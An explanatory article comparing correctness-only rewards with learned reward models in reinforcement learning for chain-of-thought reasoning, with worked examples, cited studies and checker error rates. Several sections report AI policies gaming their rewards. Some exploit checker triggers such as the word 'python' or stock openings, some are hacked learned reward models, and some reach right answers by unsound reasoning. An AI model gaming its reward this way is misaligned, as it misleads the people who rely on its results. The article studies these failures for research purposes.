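# Correctness-only rewards and learned reward models for chain-of-thought reasoning: what each rewards and where each fails

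## What is being rewarded when a model is trained to reason in steps?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. A chain of thought, or rationale, is the series of reasoning steps the model writes before its final answer. Developers can get these steps by asking for them, by showing the model examples, or by training for them with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a question, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on refining language models after their initial training on text, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use this kind of training successfully for reasoning.

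A correctness-only reward depends only on whether the model's final answer matches a reference answer. A learned reward model is a second model, trained beforehand, that gives the solution or each of its steps a numerical score, called the learned score. Some training runs compute a combined reward from both.

A small word problem can show how correctness-only rewards and learned reward models differ. Sam has 9 dimes, his father gives him 7 more, and he shares them all equally with his sister. How many does he keep? The reference answer is 8. *Improving Language Model Reasoning with Self-motivated Learning* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a shorter version without the sister to contrast a good rationale, 9 + 7 = 16, with a bad one, 9 − 7 = 2. The extra step allows more kinds of failure. Here are five invented responses.

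| Response | Text | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 + 7 = 16, and 16 / 2 = 8. | 8 |
| B | 9 − 7 = 2, so Sam keeps 8. | 8 |
| C | 9 + 7 = 16, and 16 / 2 = 7. | 7 |
| D | 9 − 7 = 2, and 2 / 2 = 1. | 1 |
| E | Sharing equally splits each lot of dimes in two. Half of 9 is about 4 and half of 7 is about 4, so Sam keeps 4 + 4 = 8. | 8 |

### How a reward changes the policy

The policy is the model in training. It writes several responses to the same question, and because it draws tokens at random the responses differ. Each gets a reward. The training program then subtracts the average reward for the question from each response's own reward, and the difference is that response's advantage:

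advantage of response i = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

where G is the number of responses. Finally the program adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that would make the response more probable, multiplied by the advantage. A positive advantage therefore makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The five responses receive 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the average of 0.6 gives A, B and E an advantage of +0.4 each, and C and D −0.6 each. If all five had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the question.

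Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek that is popular for reasoning tasks, also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the advantage but not its sign. As Lambert points out, the division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right. When one response in eight is right, the division raises its advantage from 0.875 to about 2.65, but when four are right, it raises the advantage of each only from 0.5 to 1. Some researchers leave the division out because of this extra weight.

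GRPO with a reward for the whole response also gives every token in it the same advantage. Responses A and C both open with the sound step 9 + 7 = 16. If each response counts equally, that step receives +0.4 from A and −0.6 from C, or −0.2 in total. The unsound opening 9 − 7 = 2 receives +0.4 from B and −0.6 from D, which is also −0.2. So on these five samples, the correctness-only reward doesn't favor the sound opening over the unsound one. Over many samples it does, provided that sound openings lead to right answers more often.

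Enough updates of this kind can carry the policy far from the model it started as. Feng and colleagues warn that a policy can learn to write complete gibberish that happens to get a high learned score. The common safeguard is a KL penalty. The trainers keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one from which training began, as a reference model, and they charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' distributions over possible responses y:

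KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, and the sum runs over all responses. The divergence is zero when both models give every response the same probability, and it becomes large when the policy often writes responses that the reference model would almost never write. Trainers can't compute this sum for a language model, so they estimate it from samples, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains. In the simplest estimate, each sampled response contributes its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. A response that is twice as likely under the policy contributes log 2, about 0.69. Feng and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward, R = r − β·KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO normally puts the penalty in the training objective instead.

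*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from the known result that, if training were perfect, this arrangement would produce a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Two responses with the same reward therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as they had at the start. In the paper's toy example, the starting model gives five outputs the probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three, which can stand for responses A, B and E, are right. As β shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy approaches 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. In that limit the wrong answers are gone, but B is still more than twice as likely as A, as it was before training.

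Without the penalty, any mixture of A, B and E earns the full reward, including a policy that writes B every time. Dymetman notes that some work from 2025 drops the penalty as too conservative for long chains of thought. When the policy cannot represent the ideal distribution, which Dymetman takes to be the normal case, a small β tends to concentrate probability on a few correct outputs, and a right-or-wrong reward does not ensure that their reasoning is sound.

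### The checker and the learned reward model

A correctness-only reward needs a checker, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. In Lambert's example, the problem is to sum the primes below 20. The response adds them up and puts 77 in a box, a typesetting convention that makes the answer easy to find. The checker matches the boxed number to the reference answer, 77, and returns 1. It would still return 1 if the working above the box were nonsense. For code, the checker is typically a set of unit tests.

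Checkers take little compute to run and their verdicts are hard to dispute, but *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes two limits. A checker needs a question with an accessible answer or specification, and most checkers give feedback only once, at the end of a solution that may be very long. A learned reward model can score solutions to questions that have no reference answer, and it can score the steps along the way, but its scores are predictions and can be wrong.

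An outcome reward model is a learned reward model that predicts whether a solution's final answer is right. It is trained on solutions labelled right or wrong by their final answers, and a checker may well have supplied those labels. Once trained, however, it uses only the question and the solution, not the correct answer. Given response C, a checker compares 7 with the correct answer, 8, and returns 0. An outcome reward model might return a probability of 0.3 that the answer is right, or 0.9 if it fails to detect the error in 16 / 2 = 7. A process reward model is instead trained to score each reasoning step.

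Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Liu and colleagues note that people often call reward models "verifier models", whereas the "verifier" in Dymetman's paper is whatever classifies an output as correct or incorrect, which in mathematics is usually a checker. "Outcome reward" commonly means the checker's result, while an "outcome reward model" is a learned model. Lambert reserves the second term for a model trained on right-or-wrong labels, but Liu and colleagues use it for any learned model that scores a whole response, including one trained on human preferences. Lambert's narrower sense is more useful here because it separates a program that compares answers from a model that predicts whether an answer is right.

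### Right answers and sound reasoning

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or flawed, which makes four cases. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls them near ideal (right answer, sound reasoning), lucky guess (right answer, flawed reasoning), near miss (wrong answer, sound reasoning) and fully bad (wrong answer, flawed reasoning). A near miss must still contain a slip somewhere, because reasoning that is sound throughout cannot end in a wrong answer. The table shows what each kind of reward would give in each case if it made no errors.

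| Case | Responses | Checker | Perfect outcome reward model | Perfect process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound | A | 1 | high | every step right |
| Right, flawed | B, E | 1 | high | at least one step wrong |
| Wrong, near miss | C | 0 | low | only the slip wrong |
| Wrong, flawed | D | 0 | low | wrong from the first step |

The checker only separates right answers from wrong ones. Feng and colleagues also point out that a correctness-only reward cannot grade rationales within either group. A perfect outcome reward model has the same limitation because it would reproduce the checker's verdicts exactly. Only a score that depends on the steps can separate all four combinations of right or wrong answers and sound or flawed reasoning.

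Even then, the step scores have to be combined into one number, and the options Lambert lists include the average, the minimum and a sum weighted towards later steps. Suppose a good step scores 1 and a bad one scores 0. C scores 1 and then 0. D scores 0 for the subtraction, but its second step, 2 / 2 = 1, is correct given what comes before it, so it would score 1 if each step were labelled by itself. The average is then one half for both responses and the minimum is zero for both, while the weighted sum ranks D above C, the near miss. Labelling every step after the first error as wrong would avoid this.

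A chain of thought can contain an error and still give a valid argument for its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 chains of thought that contained a reasoning error but reached the right answer. Eight of the errors were in an exploratory branch or were repaired before the conclusion, seven concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic mistakes that did not affect the requested conclusion. The argument for the answer failed in only two. Right-but-flawed solutions such as B and E are like those two, because removing the faulty part leaves no valid argument for 8.

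*TRACE* (2026), which scores chains of thought by the quality of their argument, describes several ways a chain can score high and still end in a wrong answer: an arithmetic mistake in the final step, as in C, a misread question, or the choice of the wrong option after correct reasoning. *TRACE* classifies all of these as false positives. That label fits if the score is supposed to predict whether the answer is correct, but a fairly high score for C is not an error if the score is supposed to measure the reasoning.

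Wang and colleagues tested whether existing learned scores make these distinctions. They sampled solutions to mathematics and coding problems from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and had human raters judge the intermediate steps with help from arithmetic checkers and code execution. They then compared the correctness reward with two process reward models. All three tracked the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Near misses scored close to fully bad solutions, and lucky guesses scored about as well as good ones. The correctness reward does this by construction, so the informative result is the one for the process reward models, though it rests on two small models and the paper uses it to motivate a reward of its own.

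Suppose a learned reward model gives each of Sam's five solutions a single score. The scores below, like the solutions, are invented. The scores average 0.92, and the last two columns give the advantages under each reward.

| Response | Invented learned score | Advantage, correctness-only | Advantage, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (sound, right) | 1.8 | +0.4 | +0.88 |
| B (jumps to the answer) | 0.2 | +0.4 | −0.72 |
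| C (near miss) | 1.5 | −0.6 | +0.58 |
| D (wrong throughout) | −1.3 | −0.6 | −2.22 |
| E (fluent, flawed, right) | 2.4 | +0.4 | +1.48 |

The learned score penalizes B, which the checker could not do, so training would now make that response less likely. It also ranks C well above D. But a positive advantage for C raises the probability of the whole response, including the error 16 / 2 = 7.

E is the serious problem because the learned reward model gives it the highest score of the five despite its faulty reasoning. Its answer is right only because the errors from rounding 4.5 down and 3.5 up cancel out. If Sam's father had given him 9 dimes, the same method would have produced 4 + 4 = 8, when the correct answer is 9. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) describes schoolchildren who also get right answers by a faulty method. They work out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and attaching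 a minus sign, which gives the correct −3 but fails on (−5) − (−8).

E ties with A under the correctness-only reward but gets the largest push in the group under the learned score. Its opening step receives +1.48 from E alone, slightly more than the +1.46 that the step 9 + 7 = 16 receives from A and C combined. According to the formula for the ideal policy, training on these scores would eventually multiply the odds of E against A by about 1.8 with β at 1, and by about 400 with β at 0.1.

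## What does a correctness-only reward teach, and why does it work?

The simplest way to use a correctness-only reward is to filter the model's own outputs. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tried this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is small and old by current standards. The procedure has four steps.

1. The model sees a few questions with worked rationales, and then writes a rationale and an answer for every question in a training set.
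2. A program discards every rationale whose answer doesn't match the reference.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the rationales that remain, which means training it further to reproduce them.
4. The newly trained model writes a fresh set of rationales, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops improving.

Zelikman and colleagues don't check the reasoning; they assume that rationales are better if they lead to right answers. Training a model on such rationales raised its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, from 36.6% with worked examples alone to 68.8%. The same model reached 60.0% when trained to answer without rationales. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1%, compared with 5.8% for training without rationales.

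A question that the model never gets right contributes nothing to this cycle. For these questions, the researchers added a step they call rationalization. They gave the model the right answer as a hint, had it write a rationale leading to that answer, and then trained it on the rationale with the hint removed. Accuracy rose further, to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA and 10.7% on GSM8K.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that their filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The main difference is that the filter drops wrong answers, so they have no direct effect on the model, whereas the reinforcement learning described above gives them a negative advantage.

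### DeepSeek-R1 and its choice of reward

Three years later, in *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning with a checker to a far larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base. They trained it with GRPO without first showing it any worked solutions. At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Training ran for 10,400 steps and produced R1-Zero.

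Its reward gave equal weight to the checker's verdict on the answer and to format, mainly whether the reasoning was between designated tags. The format part means the reward was not strictly correctness-only, but neither part depended on what the reasoning said. The developers left out mathematical proofs because proofs are hard to check automatically.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer during training and included more checking and more alternative approaches, although the reward did not directly score either.

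R1-Zero's reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, the developers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, and they added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. In a separate test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered performance. R1 scored 79.8% on the same examination.

Guo and colleagues give two reasons for keeping learned reward models out of training on reasoning tasks. They had observed that these models are open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes more compute and complicates the whole process. They had also tried process reward models early on, but found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to decide whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't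 scale. They did find process reward models useful for choosing among finished responses, and they caution that their failures don't show that the approach cannot work.

These reasons come from the developers' experience, not from a controlled comparison of the two rewards on reasoning. The training curve they use to illustrate reward hacking comes from a run that used a model trained to score helpfulness. They did use learned rewards for general requests, such as writing, in the last 400 steps of R1's training.

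According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, most open reasoning models now rely on automatic checks of this kind. Guo and colleagues also found that a language model, rather than a fixed rule, can reliably compare a short answer with the reference. The reward still doesn't depend on the reasoning.

### Why a reward that ignores the reasoning can improve it

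A correctness-only reward gives responses A and B to the problem about Sam's dimes the same reward. Sound reasoning such as A's can still receive more reward on average, because it reaches the right answer more often.

Let s be the share of the policy's responses that use sound reasoning, counting near misses such as C as sound. Let a be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, and b the chance that flawed reasoning does. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

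r̄ = s·a + (1 − s)·b

Sound responses earn a on average, so their average advantage is

a − r̄ = (1 − s)(a − b)

and the average advantage of flawed responses is b − r̄ = −s(a − b). Whenever a is larger than b, training favors sound reasoning, even though no single reward depends on it.

The table shows the result when half the responses use sound reasoning (s = 0.5) and sound reasoning succeeds 95% of the time (a = 0.95). The last column gives the share of right answers that rest on sound reasoning, s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b). The same share of the rationales that a filter like STaR's keeps would be sound.

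| Chance of a right answer from flawed reasoning (b) | Average advantage of sound reasoning | Sound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 50% |

These advantages assume a large group. In a group of 16, each response's own reward has a weight of one sixteenth in the average, which shrinks every advantage by a sixteenth. The advantage also doesn't account for how often sound responses occur. Multiplying it by s gives the total push from sound responses, s(1 − s)(a − b). With b at 0.05, this is 0.225 when half the responses are sound, but only about 0.009 when one in a hundred is.

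The value of b depends heavily on the kind of question. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right once in a thousand attempts. A blind guess is right 50% of the time on yes-or-no questions and 20% of the time on CommonsenseQA, where Zelikman and colleagues note that simple heuristics, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, raise the rate to about 30%. They found that tasks with a high chance of guessing right yield many poor rationales, and they left filtering these out as an open problem. R1's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, where a blind guess is right between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

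Flawed reasoning can do much better than a blind guess. Suppose response E, which halves each lot of dimes separately, always rounds a half to the nearest even number. On problems where the total divides equally, this method is right if both lots are even. If both are odd, the two rounding errors cancel in half the cases. When these two kinds of problem are equally common, the method is right 75% of the time, and sound reasoning has an average advantage over the group of only 0.1.

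The push vanishes when the model can recall the answer, because sound and flawed rationales then end in the same answer, and a and b are both close to 1. STaR's rationalization step has a similar weakness, since the model is given the answer before it writes the rationale. In their arithmetic experiments, Zelikman and colleagues observed that wrong working nearly always led to a wrong answer, but this held less reliably when the model had been given the answer.

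Repeated training on the same questions can also raise b, because the flawed responses that remain are increasingly those that happen to reach the right answer to that question. New questions counteract this, because a method such as E's will fail on some of them. The argument for correctness-only rewards therefore depends on a wide variety of questions, ideally ones on which faulty and sound methods give different answers.

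### Evidence that the reasoning improves

Accuracy can rise because a policy reasons better or because it guesses better. In an early attempt to separate the two, Zelikman and colleagues took questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after training and asked 20 crowdworkers to rank the rationales by how well they justified the answer. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the earlier one. They also strongly preferred the model's rationales to human-written ones, which Zelikman and colleagues took as a sign of how hard it is to collect good human rationales. These rankings measure how convincing a rationale is, and a convincing rationale can still be invalid.

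More recent work has centred on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is right. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over pass@k results. Several groups found that trained models do better than their starting models on a single attempt but can do worse when both get many attempts, and concluded that the training mostly concentrates probability on solutions the starting model could already produce. Other groups argue that longer or more carefully scaled training does extend what a model can solve.

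Pass@k counts lucky guesses, which weakens it as evidence in this dispute. Suppose a model never solves a problem properly but reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning in one attempt out of a hundred. With 256 independent attempts, it would still pass about 92% of the time. A starting model that writes varied but faulty solutions can therefore look very capable at large k.

Wen and colleagues (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K to deal with this. It counts a question as solved only if at least one of the K responses has both a right answer and valid reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) cites the work as showing that rewards for final answers alone can influence the reasoning. CoT-Pass@K measures the right thing, but it needs a judge to decide whether the reasoning is valid, and a judge that overrates fluent solutions would give credit to E.

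*Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained on final answers become better at judging solutions, using ProcessBench, a benchmark of correct and flawed solutions to mathematics problems. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on the flawed solutions and on the correct ones, so a model cannot score well by approving everything. One small model recognized every correct GSM8K solution but only 15.5% of the flawed ones, which gave it an F1 score of 26.8.

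Across the whole benchmark, R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, scored 83.7. The best process reward model in the comparison scored 78.3, although it was built for this kind of task. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model the same size as QwQ-32B, scored 49.3. Each model was also better at judging solutions to problems it could solve itself. R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it had solved the problem and 69% when it had not, based on the published counts.

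R1's training included worked examples and learned rewards for general requests, although Feng, Chen and colleagues describe both R1 and QwQ-32B as products of pure reinforcement learning. Their own training run is a cleaner test of a correctness-only reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems with a rule-based reward, and its F1 score on ProcessBench rose along with its accuracy. On the easier problem sets, F1 climbed steeply within the first 80 steps, though part of that rise may only reflect the base model learning to answer in the requested form.

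Judging a solution is also a different skill from writing a sound one. When models rated their own solutions to difficult problems, sometimes fewer than 10% of the solutions they approved were right. Stronger models were more reliable but had the same problem.

One small experiment suggests the opposite. Palandye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with a correctness-only reward. Accuracy rose from 33% to 54%, but the share of valid reasoning fell from 56% to 40%. They measured validity on only 45 questions, so the drop amounts to about seven solutions and could be chance. They also report CoT-Pass@1, but their version counts only right answers. Taken together, these results make it plausible that correctness-only rewards can improve reasoning, but they don't show that reasoning improves as much as accuracy does.

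### No signal and no partial credit

A correctness-only reward teaches nothing when every response in a group receives the same reward. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability μ and writes N independent responses, the chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − μᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

With 16 responses per question, as in R1's training, a question the policy gets right half the time almost always gives a signal. A question it gets right 1% of the time gives a signal in about 15% of groups, and one it gets right 0.1% of the time does so in about 1.6%. The formula is symmetrical, so very easy questions are as uninformative as very hard ones. Gupta and Joshi mention a common remedy, the DAPO algorithm, which leaves out groups whose responses all get the same reward.

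The starting model must therefore already succeed sometimes. Zelikman and colleagues could not get their procedure to work with GPT-2, an older and weaker model than GPT-J, even on arithmetic. DeepSeek's early runs with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. But size is not the only factor. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and it reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version.

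Even a group with mixed rewards can miss the best solutions. Plyusov and colleagues calculate the chance that a group gives a signal but contains no example of some rare kind of correct response. If that kind has probability τ, the chance is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

Suppose the policy answers correctly half the time, but only 2% of its responses are both correct and soundly reasoned. With 2 responses per question, the chance of an update from a group with no such response is 48%. It rises to 84% with 8 responses and falls to 52% with 32. Small groups often give no signal because their answers are all right or all wrong, while large groups are more likely to include the rare sound solution. Between these sizes, training often reinforces correct answers with unsound reasoning because the group contains no sound ones.

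The experiments in *F-GRPO* fit this pattern, although they measure the variety of right answers rather than the quality of reasoning. Training with groups of 8 responses gave better results than groups of 2 on a single attempt but worse over 256 attempts. *F-GRPO* proposes multiplying each group's advantages by (1 − X/N)ᵞ, where X of the group's N responses are right and γ sets the strength, so that questions the policy already answers well count for less. With groups of 8, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%.

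Near misses such as response C get no credit either, and on hard problems most sound responses are near misses. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer 30% of the time and flawed reasoning 2%, then 70% of sound responses are near misses, and training makes each of them less likely. If half the responses are sound, sound reasoning still has a positive average advantage of 0.14, but the policy needs many samples before that average outweighs the individual penalties. If no response in the group is right, a solution with one small slip gets the same advantage as a nonsensical one, which is zero.

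### When the checker is wrong

So far the argument has assumed that the checker's verdicts are correct. In practice a checker can reject a right answer, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, a false positive. If both kinds of error occur at random, their effect on the derivation is simple. Let FP be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and FN the share of right answers that it rejects. The chance of a reward is then FP for a wrong answer and 1 − FN for a right one. The difference is

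J = 1 − FP − FN

and the average advantage of sound reasoning becomes J(1 − s)(a − b). A perfect checker has J = 1. At J = 0 its verdicts carry no information, and below zero training favors wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J is about 0.90. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J is about 0.50. The advantage of 0.45 in the example would fall to 0.40 with the rule-based checker and to 0.23 with the language model.

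Rule-based checkers typically err by rejecting correct answers (false negatives). For example, they may fail to recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct. Acceptance rates also depend on settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Some false positives also come from programming errors. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

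Tests for code tend to fail in the other direction, because a wrong program can pass every test someone thought to write. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi include, Rajan (2026) sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software problems, and found known-incorrect solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of them.

Training can tolerate a lot of random error in the rewards. In another study from the survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers to them earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. But J alone does not predict whether training will succeed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed, even though J was 0.4, compared with 0.2 for Qwen.

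Checker errors that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic task in which the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it trained with a reliable checker. When the trigger was instead a response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because its average reward was too low for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a language model that approved stock openings. By the end, 94.26% of the policy's outputs read "Thought Process:".

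Not every persistent error has this effect. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with a separate set of about a hundred per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the model trained with the larger set did only 0.20 points better, and the analysis put an upper limit of 0.75 points on the difference. Of the 2,821 rewarded responses that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, about 48% were wrong programs, and the rest reflected faults in the tests.

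Zhang found the same wrong outputs in samples from the untrained model, and their share did not grow during training. Training apparently did not teach the policy to exploit the gaps in the tests. This may not hold for larger models or longer runs, since the experiment covered only small models and its main comparison stopped at 400 steps.

When a checker makes such errors, the reward can rise while correctness falls. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a checker that accepts all right answers and some wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 60% of responses early in training, and 10% of those are wrong. Later it accepts 70%, and 30% of those are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.60 to 0.70, but the share of all responses that are right has fallen from 54% to 49%. In general, correctness falls when the growing share of wrong answers among accepted responses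 outweighs the rise in the acceptance rate.

They also prove that no monitoring method can reliably detect the accepted errors from the training record alone, even if it includes every question, response and reward. The record would look the same whether all the accepted responses were correct or some were wrong. A separate audit of some accepted responses helps by establishing whether they are really correct. In their experiments, a correction based on such audits reduced the accepted errors and increased correctness.

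The same analysis applies when the goal is sound reasoning and the checker always judges answers correctly. Gupta and Joshi note that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive in this case. As a test of soundness, the checker has a false-positive rate of b and a false-negative rate of 1 − a, so J equals a − b, the gap that drives the improvement in reasoning. The rewards alone aren't enough to estimate a or b, so someone has to examine the solutions.

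## How often does a right answer rest on flawed reasoning?

The share of a model's right answers that rest on flawed reasoning depends on the questions as well as the model, so a rate measured on one set of questions may not hold on another. In the last section's example, sound reasoning reaches the right answer 95% of the time and flawed reasoning 5%. If half of the responses are sound, 5% of the right answers rest on flawed reasoning. On harder questions, where only one response in ten is sound, the same success rates give 32%. The measured share also depends on who judges the reasoning and how strict they are.

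### Human and model judges

One of the most detailed counts comes from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with a correctness-only reward, then had it solve problems from AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier school competition), MATH-500 and OlympiadBench (olympiad-level problems). Four doctoral students with advanced mathematical training read the solutions and set aside any they felt unable to judge. Of 403 solutions with right answers, they found 152 (38%) flawed.

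Annotators judged the reasoning flawed in 14% of right answers on MATH-500, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench. These figures combine this model's answers with those of a second model, which the researchers trained on a learned score. The same people judged the same two models on all four collections, so the choice of questions alone can change the rate almost fourfold.

Reading solutions this closely is slow, so Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge larger numbers of them. They first compared its verdicts with the human ones on 859 solutions from the two models, all with right answers.

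| | Gemini: sound | Gemini: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: sound | 462 | 93 |
| Humans: flawed | 9 | 295 |

Gemini caught 295 of the 304 solutions that humans had judged flawed, but humans had accepted 93 (24%) of the 388 solutions it called flawed. Mang and colleagues report a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 83.2%, and conclude that Gemini catches almost all flawed solutions and rarely makes a false accusation. Those percentages describe its verdicts of "sound", so they don't support the claim about false accusations. Using Gemini's verdicts would raise the flawed share from 38% to 46% for the model trained on correctness alone.

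Other measures give very different results. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored reasoning automatically and counted a right answer as flawed if its reasoning scored below 0.8. By this measure, 63% of Qwen-2.5-7B's right answers on GSM8K were flawed, more than four times the rate that Mang's annotators found on MATH-500, which has harder problems. The models differ too, but because the higher rate was on the easier problems, the measure probably explains much of the gap. Qwen's long solutions may give it more chances to make an error, according to the paper. Across three small models and three datasets, the rates ran from 44% to 84%.

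Existing learned reward models are not a good substitute for a judge either. In the four-group test by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, the scores tracked the final answer more closely than the validity of the steps, so using low scores to count flawed solutions would miss many that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because developers typically train process reward models on solutions filtered by final answer, which teaches the models to score right answers higher.

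### Six kinds of flaw

Mang and colleagues sorted the flawed solutions from the correctness-trained model into six categories. The annotators checked and revised an initial set of categories that Gemini had generated.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero; the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
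| Inductive overgeneralization | Finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After some confused working, writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the largest possible area, which the question asks for, does occur in that case | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

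Response B to the problem about Sam's dimes, which gets 2 and then announces 8, contains a miracle step.

Numerical coincidences can be elaborate. In one problem, a point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up by 2 and reflected in the y-axis, and this process happens six times. Given the final point, the model had to find the starting point. It counted each reversed operation as a reversal of the whole process, so it stopped after six operations, having undone the process only twice. Its answer was still right, for a reason it didn't notice. Applying the process twice returns any point to where it started, so undoing it twice gives the same point as undoing it six times.

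The form of a question can also let a wrong solution produce the right answer. When the solution to an AIME problem is a fraction m/n, the question often asks for m + n so that the answer is a whole number. In an example from the instructions for Gemini, a faulty method gives a probability of 9/20 instead of the correct 7/22, but m + n is 29 for both.

Some of the six kinds of flaw are much less serious than others. A missing check that x isn't zero is often easy to repair, and an error that doesn't affect the conclusion may still leave a valid argument, as it does in most of the cases examined in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. These two kinds, neglected preconditions and outcome irrelevance, make up 49 of the 131 flaws in the table. If the 152 flawed solutions divide in the same proportions, not counting either kind would lower the flawed share from 38% to about 24%. That would be too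 generous, because under the instructions outcome irrelevance also includes pairs of errors that cancel out, like the two rounding errors in response E.

Right answers with flawed reasoning matter more as a model gets more attempts. Mang and colleagues measured this with Standard Pass@N (ordinary pass@k) and Verified Pass@N, which also requires Gemini to accept the reasoning. On AIME 2024, the standard measure kept rising, while the verified one began to level off at around 64 attempts. With 1,024 attempts per question, the correctness-trained model reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of questions, but did so with reasoning Gemini accepted on only 26.7%.

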